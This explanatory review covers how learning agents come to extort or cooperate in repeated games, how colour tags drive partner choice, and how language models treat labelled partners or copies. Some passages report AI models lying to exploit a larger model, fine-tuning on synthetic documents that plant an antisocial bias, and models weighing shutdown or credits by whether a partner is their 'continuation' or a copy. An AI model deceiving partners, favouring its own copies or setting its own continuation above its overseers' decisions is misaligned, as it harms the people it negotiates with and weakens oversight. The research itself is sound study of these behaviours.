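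With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Each of them was maximising only its own reward.

### From inference to extortion

Two learners that train only with each other usually learn to defect. At first, neither responds reliably to the other's earlier moves, so defecting earns 1 point more per round. Weis and colleagues propose that the mixed pool prevents this through a chain of steps, which they tested in separate experiments.

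The researchers first trained a PPI agent against fixed strategies alone. When they paired it with a particular strategy, it moved towards the best response to that strategy within a single game. They call this in-context co-player inference. The network's weights stay the same during the game, and only its hidden state changes as it processes more of its partner's moves.

An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts how William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in the repeated game can enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. A simple strategy of this kind always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates in a fraction q of the rounds, the extorter cooperates in 0.8q of them. Over a long game, their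 average points per round are

extorter: 2q − 0.8q = 1.2q

partner: 2 × 0.8q − q = 0.6q.

The extorter earns twice as much as its partner whatever the partner does. A partner that wants the highest score for itself should still cooperate every time, because it then earns 0.6 points per round rather than nothing. The extorter then gets 1.2 points, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation. If the partner always defects, the extorter also earns nothing, and its strategy works only on partners that change their behaviour to earn more.

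Weis and colleagues froze the agent that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies and trained a new agent with it as the only partner. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the points. The extorter earned about 0.9 points per round with PPI and about 1.25 when the researchers repeated the experiment with A2C. They suggest that either the frozen PPI agent was harder to exploit or A2C found a better way to exploit its partner. The A2C extorter's play was irregular, which they take as a sign of a complex strategy aimed at its partner's particular weaknesses.

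### When two extorters meet

If both players use the 80% strategy, cooperation dies out, because each cooperates slightly less often than its partner did. But each player now has a partner that rewards cooperation. One extra act of cooperation loses the player 1 point, but it makes the partner cooperate next with probability 0.8, which gains the player 1.6 points on average. Training therefore pushes both players to cooperate more, even though each still tries to maximize its own score.

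Weis and colleagues paired two of their trained extorters, without the rest of the pool, and let both continue to learn. The PPI agents became more cooperative within each game, as each adapted to the other's pressure, and also from one game to the next, as their weights changed. The A2C agents also became more cooperative at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. In the mixed pool, A2C also led to cooperation, perhaps because the games with fixed strategies kept rewarding the agents for adapting.

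The idea that mutual extortion can produce cooperation comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trained two kinds of learner together. Naive learners remembered only the current game and updated their weights after every batch of games. Learning-aware agents remembered many games, so they could see how a naive learner changed in response to their moves. They extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which was which. When the researchers removed the naive learners from the pool, the learning-aware agents defected.

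Weis and colleagues showed that this division into two kinds of learner is unnecessary. Their agents adapt to a partner within a game, as the naive learners did between games, and learn to extort through slower changes to their weights. Training against varied fixed strategies is enough for them to learn to adapt.

The outcome also depends on the learning rule. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network in the same mixed pool with an older rule, the whole group ended up defecting. The older rule gave too much weight to rewards in the current game and too little to the effect on the partner's later behaviour.

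A different method produced a similar split between partners in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). The method trains a network to decide how an agent should change its policy after every 20-round match, using only the agent's own experience. The agent initially trained with copies of itself (40%), naive learners (40%) and partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected (20%). By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. When the agent played its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the agent had got the learner to cooperate by changing its own behaviour over time.

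Two copies of Lee and colleagues' agent cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. This is weaker support for the mutual extortion account, because when copies played each other in training, the experimenters gave each copy the average of their two scores, which directly rewarded cooperation between them. Weis and colleagues' learners each received only their own points.

### Telling the agent who its partner is

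Weis and colleagues then changed the mixed pool in two ways, and both changes led the learners to defect against each other.

One version removed the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only with another learner. For the PPI agents, it also replaced the initial games between fixed strategies with random sequences of moves. The result fits the proposed chain, since the agents no longer had a reason to learn to adapt.

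In the other version, they kept the fixed strategies but gave the agent a description of its partner at the start of each game. For a fixed strategy, the description listed the log-probability of each move in each of the five possible situations. This gave the agent its partner's exact type, which is much more information than a tag. For another learner, the description was a list of zeros, which worked as a tag because it identified the partner as a learner without indicating how it would play.

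Extra information led to a worse outcome because half of the partners in Weis and colleagues' pool were also learning, and the information changed what they learned. Two learners earn 100 points each if both cooperate throughout, and nothing if both defect throughout. With a fixed pool, the information could not lower the best achievable score, because an agent can always ignore it. In the example with unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, an agent that knew its partner's type from the start could earn 200 points with an unconditional cooperator and 100 with a tit-for-tat player. Its average would be 150, which is 1 point more than it gets by defecting once to find out.

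The training objective shows how this can happen. Without descriptions, an agent has to maximise

½ × (score with fixed strategies) + ½ × (score with learners)

using a single policy that starts every game in the same way. The habits it forms with fixed strategies, such as testing a partner and adjusting to its replies, carry over to games with other learners. Those habits make it possible for a learner to influence its partner, so extortion and then cooperation can begin to pay.

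When the agent is given descriptions of its partners, it can treat games against fixed strategies and games against other learners as separate problems. It can look up the best response to a fixed strategy without observing any moves, so it doesn't need to learn to infer the strategy from play. In the remaining games, the list of zeros shows that its partner is another learner. Training on those games is much like training without fixed strategies, and it also ends in mutual defection.

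This explanation combines two effects that the experiment did not separate. The descriptions removed the need to infer a fixed strategy's type, which Weis and colleagues emphasise, and they also let the agent keep a separate policy for learners. An experimenter could separate these effects by telling the agent only whether its partner was a fixed strategy or a learner, so that it still had to infer which fixed strategy it faced. If cooperation survived, the need for inference would be the important factor, whereas if cooperation collapsed, the ability to keep a separate policy for learners would be enough to destroy it.

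### Cooperation with some partners only

The agents learned to treat partners differently even though their partners' identities were hidden. Weis and colleagues looked at how play developed within single games partway through training in the mixed pool. When two learners met, both began by trying to extort, and then cooperation increased. Learners mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not behave much like tit-for-tat. These agents had to rely on what their partners did to tell them apart, whereas the agents trained with descriptions could read the description.

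The learners' cooperation is therefore conditional, and it does not protect a partner that always cooperates. The best response to such a partner is still to defect in every round, and half of the training games reward the agent for finding best responses to fixed strategies.

It is less clear whether the agents cooperate with any partner that returns enough cooperation or have learned to identify other learners by a particular pattern of moves. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found such patterns in strategies that they had evolved to take over a population. One strategy opened by cooperating twice and then defecting. It then cooperated with opponents that had made the same three moves, as long as they kept cooperating, and defected against nearly all others. Nobody had programmed this "handshake",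 which lets a strategy recognise its copies without any visible marker.

Learners that train together could develop a handshake too. Cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs, would help to detect one, but Weis and colleagues do not report any cross-play results. Lee and colleagues paired agents from different runs of their own method, and these agents cooperated about as well as exact copies did.

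Weis and colleagues also did not test whether the agents' decisions depend on more than the previous round. A longer record should help against random strategies, because a partner that has just cooperated might have a 90% or a 10% chance of cooperating again, depending on its strategy. The agents' gradual improvement within a game suggests that they use such a record. A direct test would compare their choices when the previous round was the same but earlier rounds differed.

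### From a small network to language models

Weis and colleagues hope that their result will extend to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI agents. These models already learn from context and train on very varied data, so the researchers see mixed pools as a scalable way to make them cooperate. One of them, Alexander Meulemans, told VentureBeat that developers could use standard reinforcement learning methods with partners that differ in their instructions, training or policies. The agent in the study was a small recurrent network that had learned one game with two possible moves, although VentureBeat's article describes it as a language model.

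Meulemans and colleagues' earlier study provides some evidence from a richer game. Two players collect apples, which grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed pool divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained with other methods. Learning-aware agents trained only with naive learners left those learners to do more of the cleaning. This supports the idea that a mixed pool turns exploitation into cooperation, but the pool contained naive learners rather than varied fixed strategies, and the agents were again recurrent networks.

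By contrast, standard training has so far made language models less cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families to play the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, but all of them drifted towards defection as they trained with copies of themselves. They also became greedy in the other two games.

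Piche and colleagues added some variety by also including earlier versions of the agent as partners, but every run still ended in greedy play, with 1 point per round in the prisoner's dilemma. Their full method scored 2.96, close to full cooperation. It adds a term to training that favours moves that help the partner when the agent has recently been doing well, and discourages such moves when it has been doing badly. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors, although two of the eight runs still became greedy.

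This result does not refute Weis and colleagues' proposal. An agent's earlier versions probably differ from one another much less than random strategies do, and may give the agent little practice at working out how a partner reacts. Neither study trained a language model with a pool of varied fixed strategies.

Piche and colleagues also found that a large model can be exploited. They trained a small language model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a game where players exchange messages before dividing coins. The small model sometimes lied about which player valued the coins more, and the large one accepted its proposals. This frozen partner was vulnerable to deception, whereas the one in Weis and colleagues' study was vulnerable to rewards and punishments.

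Language models trained on varied data also differ in how they treat partners. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played against fixed strategies and, in many cases, against each other. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated, depending on their partner's previous move.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
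|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played almost like tit-for-tat, and GPT-5 Nano defected nearly regardless of what its partner did. Affonso attributes these differences mainly to how each developer trains its models. The percentages take into account only the partner's last move, so they show which models reciprocate but not whether any of them infers a partner's type from a longer history.

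Hiding identities may also be harder outside the laboratory. Weis and colleagues' agents cooperated only when their input did not identify the kind of partner they had. A language model that negotiates on someone's behalf may well see the name, developer or role description of its counterpart. If the model can use this information to learn a separate strategy for other learning agents, training in a varied pool may no longer lead them to cooperate.

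## Visible group markers in a partner-choice game

Weis and colleagues' learners stopped cooperating with one another when they were given a description of what kind of partner they had. Those descriptions were always accurate, but most visible markers only roughly predict how a group's members behave. In *Statistical discrimination in learning agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues studied such markers. Their agents could see a partner's colour at once but had to learn from experience whether the partner would cooperate. The researchers controlled how well colour predicted cooperation.

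The idea of statistical discrimination goes back to work that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps published in 1972. The standard example is an employer judging job applicants. In taste-based discrimination, the decision maker simply prefers one group. If two people from different groups are expected to perform equally well, a purely statistical discriminator treats them alike, but a taste-based one still favours the person from the preferred group.

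### The stag hunt

The agents played a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can give up on the stag and catch a hare alone. The table gives the agent's points for one round, with values from the paper's worked example.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Agent defects** | 1 (T) | 1 (P) |

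A stag hunt is a game in which R > T ≥ P > S. The best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is to defect. If a partner cooperates with probability ρ, cooperating earns 3ρ points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating does better when ρ is above one third. The agent's main problem is therefore to find partners who cooperate.

### What each way of choosing earns

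Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compared four policies for a k-round game in which players can keep or change partners. Here ρ is the chance that the first partner an agent picks will cooperate.

- The visual unconditional policy picks partners of one colour, always cooperates and never leaves anyone. It earns k × (ρR + (1 − ρ)S).
- The visual reciprocator also picks by colour, but it leaves a partner who defects and tries another of the same colour. It earns kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)^k) × (R − S).
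- The aware reciprocator picks its first partner by colour and watches how everyone else behaves. From the second round on, it pairs only with cooperators. It earns (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S.
- The omniscient policy knows who cooperates from the start and earns kR. It serves as an upper limit.

Each defector the visual reciprocator meets lowers its score by R − S, or 3 points. In the formula for its score, the factor multiplying R − S is the number of defectors it can expect to meet. With eight rounds and ρ = 0.5, that number is 1 − 1/256, or almost one, so the policy earns about 24 − 3 = 21 points.

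The last column of the table below adds a case where colour is informative, with 80% of partners of the chosen colour cooperating.

| Policy | 2 rounds, ρ = 0.5 | 8 rounds, ρ = 0.5 | 8 rounds, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual unconditional | 3 | 12 | 19.2 |
| Visual reciprocator | 3.75 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| Aware reciprocator | 4.5 | 22.5 | 23.4 |
| Omniscient | 6 | 24 | 24 |

Over eight rounds, an informative colour adds 7.2 points to the visual unconditional policy's score, about 2.2 to the visual reciprocator's and 0.9 to the aware reciprocator's. Colour helps less when an agent also takes behaviour into account, but it still helps because the agent has to choose its first partner before it has seen anyone act. In the corridor, the badge that was right 80% of the time mattered at the first meeting for the same reason.

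The theory also predicts that an agent with no other information will always start with the more cooperative colour, whether 55% or 100% of that colour's members cooperate.

### A boat race with two colours

To test this with trained agents, the researchers built a video game based on David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat. Six players repeatedly cross a river to reach apples on the far bank, in boats that each need two rowers. For the first 65 timesteps of a race, barriers block the boats while the players walk around and choose whom to join. The players then have 230 timesteps to row across, and anyone who fails to arrive is out for the rest of the game.

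A rower can paddle (cooperate) or flail (defect). When both rowers paddle, the boat moves one cell every three timesteps. A flailing rower moves the boat only 10% of the time, whatever the partner does, and makes a paddling partner lose half a point. In games of eight races, a player who joined three paddlers and two flailers earned about 800 points by paddling and 490 by flailing. When paddlers were rare, flailing earned more.

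Every player is purple or teal and keeps that colour from game to game, so colour is a tag. Each player also wears a small pattern of light and dark pixels, which changes at random between games but stays the same within one. The pattern lets an agent with memory recognise an individual it has rowed with or watched. Unlike the coloured badges in the corridor, the pattern does not indicate a group.

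### Eleven equally mixed communities

The learners' partners were bots, agents that had been trained and then frozen. Each bot had earned a bonus for one kind of rowing and a penalty for the other until it almost always rowed the rewarded way. Each learner trained in a community of 20 bots, five of which were drawn at random for each game. The experimenters built 11 communities by varying one number, n, from 0 to 10. The table shows four of them.

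| n | Purple bots that cooperate | Teal bots that cooperate | Cooperators in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| 5 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| 8 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

All 11 communities had the same mixture of cooperators and defectors, and of purple and teal. They differed only in whether agents could use colour as a shortcut. If a mixed pool were enough to make agents judge partners by what they do, all the communities should have produced the same kind of agent. When n is 10, "row with purple" works as well as "row with cooperators" and requires no observation, so agents gain nothing in training by learning to observe. When n is 5, colour doesn't help, so agents have to observe behaviour to choose good partners.

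Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used two learning algorithms, each with and without a recurrent memory, in games of two or eight races. They trained one purple and one teal learner for every combination of these settings in every community, 176 agents in total. With so few runs per combination, the trend across communities is more reliable than the result for any single community.

Each learner then played 50 test games with unfamiliar bots from a community in which colour and behaviour were unrelated, so any preference for a colour had to come from training. In the first race, such a preference was reasonable because the learner could not know that colour no longer predicted behaviour. By the last of the eight races, it could have rowed with all five other players and returned to a good one.

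### Measuring choice by colour

The researchers counted how often a learner shared a boat with purple cooperators (PC), purple defectors (PD), teal cooperators (TC) and teal defectors (TD). They combined the counts into a discrimination index:

D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|.

The added terms compare partners of different colours who behave alike, and the subtracted terms compare partners of the same colour who behave differently. Suppose an agent rows 50 races: 20 with purple cooperators, 20 with purple defectors, five with teal cooperators and five with teal defectors. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. An agent that rows 20 times with cooperators of each colour and five times with defectors of each colour has an index of 0 + 0 − 15 − 15 = −30.

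In simulations, an agent that chose purely by colour scored between 28 and 48 in 95% of cases. One that chose purely by behaviour scored between −48 and −28, and one that chose at random scored between −10 and 10. A score near zero is ambiguous, because an agent that rows 35 times with purple cooperators and five times with each of the other kinds also scores zero, even though it uses both colour and behaviour.

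### What the learners did

Discrimination rose roughly linearly with the strength of the link between colour and behaviour in training. Every learner from a highly biased community had a positive index, often as high as an agent that chose only by colour. In the last race, learners from unbiased communities had slightly negative scores. The next table gives averages for learners with and without memory.

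| Learner | Races per game | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| No memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

The average of 4.6 combines learners from very different communities, so some learners with memory may still have used colour. No learner had a strongly negative index, so none reliably chose partners by behaviour. Once in a boat, the learners did react somewhat to their partner's behaviour. They mostly paddled, but with a defector they tended to flail or stop rowing. This reaction seems to have been weak in the first race, where the correlation between a learner's flailing and its partner's was between 0.06 and 0.26.

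The straight line contradicts the theory's all-or-nothing prediction. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the learners were hedging, because the colour that usually cooperates more sometimes cooperates less in a random draw of five bots. Another possibility is that when colour is only weakly linked to cooperation, the advantage of choosing by colour is small and easy to miss among the game's other chance events. By the formula for the visual unconditional policy, choosing purple over eight rounds earns 2.4 points more than choosing at random if 60% of purple players cooperate, and 12 points more if all do.

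### Would a stronger learner drop the tag?

A partner's behaviour is better evidence than its colour, so one might expect a more capable learner to stop using colour once it has seen its partners row. The theory partly supports this, since the aware reciprocator ignores colour after the first round and earns more than the two visual policies.

But choosing partners also determines what an agent observes. A visual reciprocator that starts with purple players will stay with the first purple cooperator it finds, and may never learn that the teal players are just as good. In the corridor, partners were assigned at random, so an agent with a mistaken belief about a group eventually saw evidence against it. An agent that chooses its own partners has to watch the other boats to get that evidence.

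Only learners with memory discriminated less in the last race than in the first. The theory predicts a change in this direction, but a much larger one. Even learners with memory, the more advanced algorithm and eight races did not reliably ignore colour. All the learners behaved more like the visual unconditional policy than like either reciprocator, although the information they needed was on the screen.

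Memory also cannot explain why memoryless learners discriminated less in eight-race games than in two-race games (first-race indices of 8.7 and 17.8). All learners trained for the same number of timesteps, so those in the longer games met a quarter as many new groups of partners. They may therefore have formed a weaker habit of discriminating.

Language models are far more capable than these networks, and they can use a written record of who did what. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight copies of a model into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made single decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. In some runs, Chen replaced the record of the ten rounds with a scripted one. The table shows how many more points agents then gave to a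 member of their own group than to one of the other group, with the group labels hidden at the moment of choice.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Own group had favoured the other | Groups had favoured themselves, but these two individuals had done the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
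| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

In the last column, the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent in every round, and the candidate from the other group had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models chose by the candidates' records, while the four smallest chose by group. Showing the labels moved the mid-sized models back towards choosing by group, and GPT-4.1 went from −1.6 to 0.5.

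The stronger models still used the label in some cases. Chen introduced two newcomers who had a group label but no record, and 13 of the 15 OpenAI models applied their learned favouritism to these newcomers. A strong learner may therefore stop using the label for an individual it knows but still rely on it for a stranger, much as the aware reciprocator does.

A model can also seem indifferent to groups simply because it has never seen them behave differently. After playing the ten rounds with copies of itself, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. The copies had all split evenly too, so it had seen no group pattern. When the scripted record contained one, the model followed it.

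Written reasoning also reduces the influence of tags. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers had all given. The peers belonged either to the model's own colour group or to the other one, and the colours carried no information about who was right. When the models answered directly, they adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time if the peers were from their own group and 4.2% if they were from the other. When the models reasoned first, the figures were 8.0% and 4.8%. Reasoning therefore reduced the gap between the groups from about 12 percentage points to about 3.

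### Language models and labelled partners

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the boat-race design with language models. Such a study would train models in games with partners labelled as humans, AIs or copies of themselves, and vary how well the label predicted the partner's behaviour. Piche and colleagues trained language models in social dilemmas, but they called the players only Alice and Bob. The training data in *Open Character Training* (2025) included 2,000 conversations between a model and itself, with instructions that described the other speaker as "an identical AI system". These were open-ended conversations rather than games, so no reward depended on how the model treated its copy.

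Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, came closer by training models on descriptions of a labelled group. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of about 12,000 synthetic documents each. All the sets described people using AI assistants for the same tasks, but the users' motives differed between sets. In the prosocial set, most users wanted to help others, and in the antisocial set, most wanted to exploit them.

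The models then played a trust game. A player starts with $10 and sends any part of it to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner may return some of it. The prompt described the partner as a person, an AI agent, or a user of an AI assistant, and some prompts included a record of the partner's earlier exchanges. In another version, a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The table gives the average amount sent after a record of ten generous exchanges.

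| Who decides the return | Model trained on prosocial documents | Model trained on antisocial documents |
|---|---|---|
| A person | about $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of an AI assistant | about $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |

When an AI user and a person had the same good record, the antisocial model sent the AI user about half as much. The label therefore outweighed a good deal of evidence about the individual, as colour did in the boat race.

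This may not be purely statistical discrimination, though. When Kumar and colleagues asked the models how much they expected back from the AI user if they sent the full $10, both models' answers averaged about $15. The antisocial model would have sent more if it had acted on that forecast, so its behaviour looks closer to taste-based discrimination. However, the forecast and the decision came from separate questions, and the model may not have used the forecast when deciding how much to send.

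The difference between the amounts sent to people and to devices was larger after ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little. The antisocial model sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device with the same record. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the difference was smaller, with $1.5 sent to a person and $3.5 to a device.

When antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, Qwen endorsed their account of AI users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Evidence about an individual user did little to change how often the fully trained antisocial model attributed bad intent to ambiguous requests. The rate was the same after a helpful history as after an exploitative one. But it was already 99% without any history, so an exploitative history could hardly raise it.

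Off-the-shelf models also respond to labels without any special training. In a number-guessing game in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), 12 of 28 models typically guessed 0 when told that their opponents were AIs and about 20 when told that they were human. Perfect reasoners would guess 0. Using the label makes sense here because it changes the model's prediction of its opponents' guesses.

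Other responses are harder to justify in this way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to their partner in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Six of nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores reflected only random noise.

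Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, described a partner that shared the model's whole history as either its "continuation" or its "fork", changing only that word. In a simulated economy, GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if that earned its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly all partners alike in the same setting. But when told that the score would be an average over many simulated runs, it gave more weight to credits for its copies than to credits for other models.

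These experiments tested finished models, so they do not show which part of training produced each response. An experiment modeled on the boat race could test this. Half of the partners in every training pool would cooperate, but how well the label "human" or "AI" predicted cooperation would vary between pools. Among the test partners, the label would no longer predict cooperation. The experimenters could probably assign labels freely, since models tend to accept even false labels for themselves. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that were given a false name for their own model family repeated it in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%.
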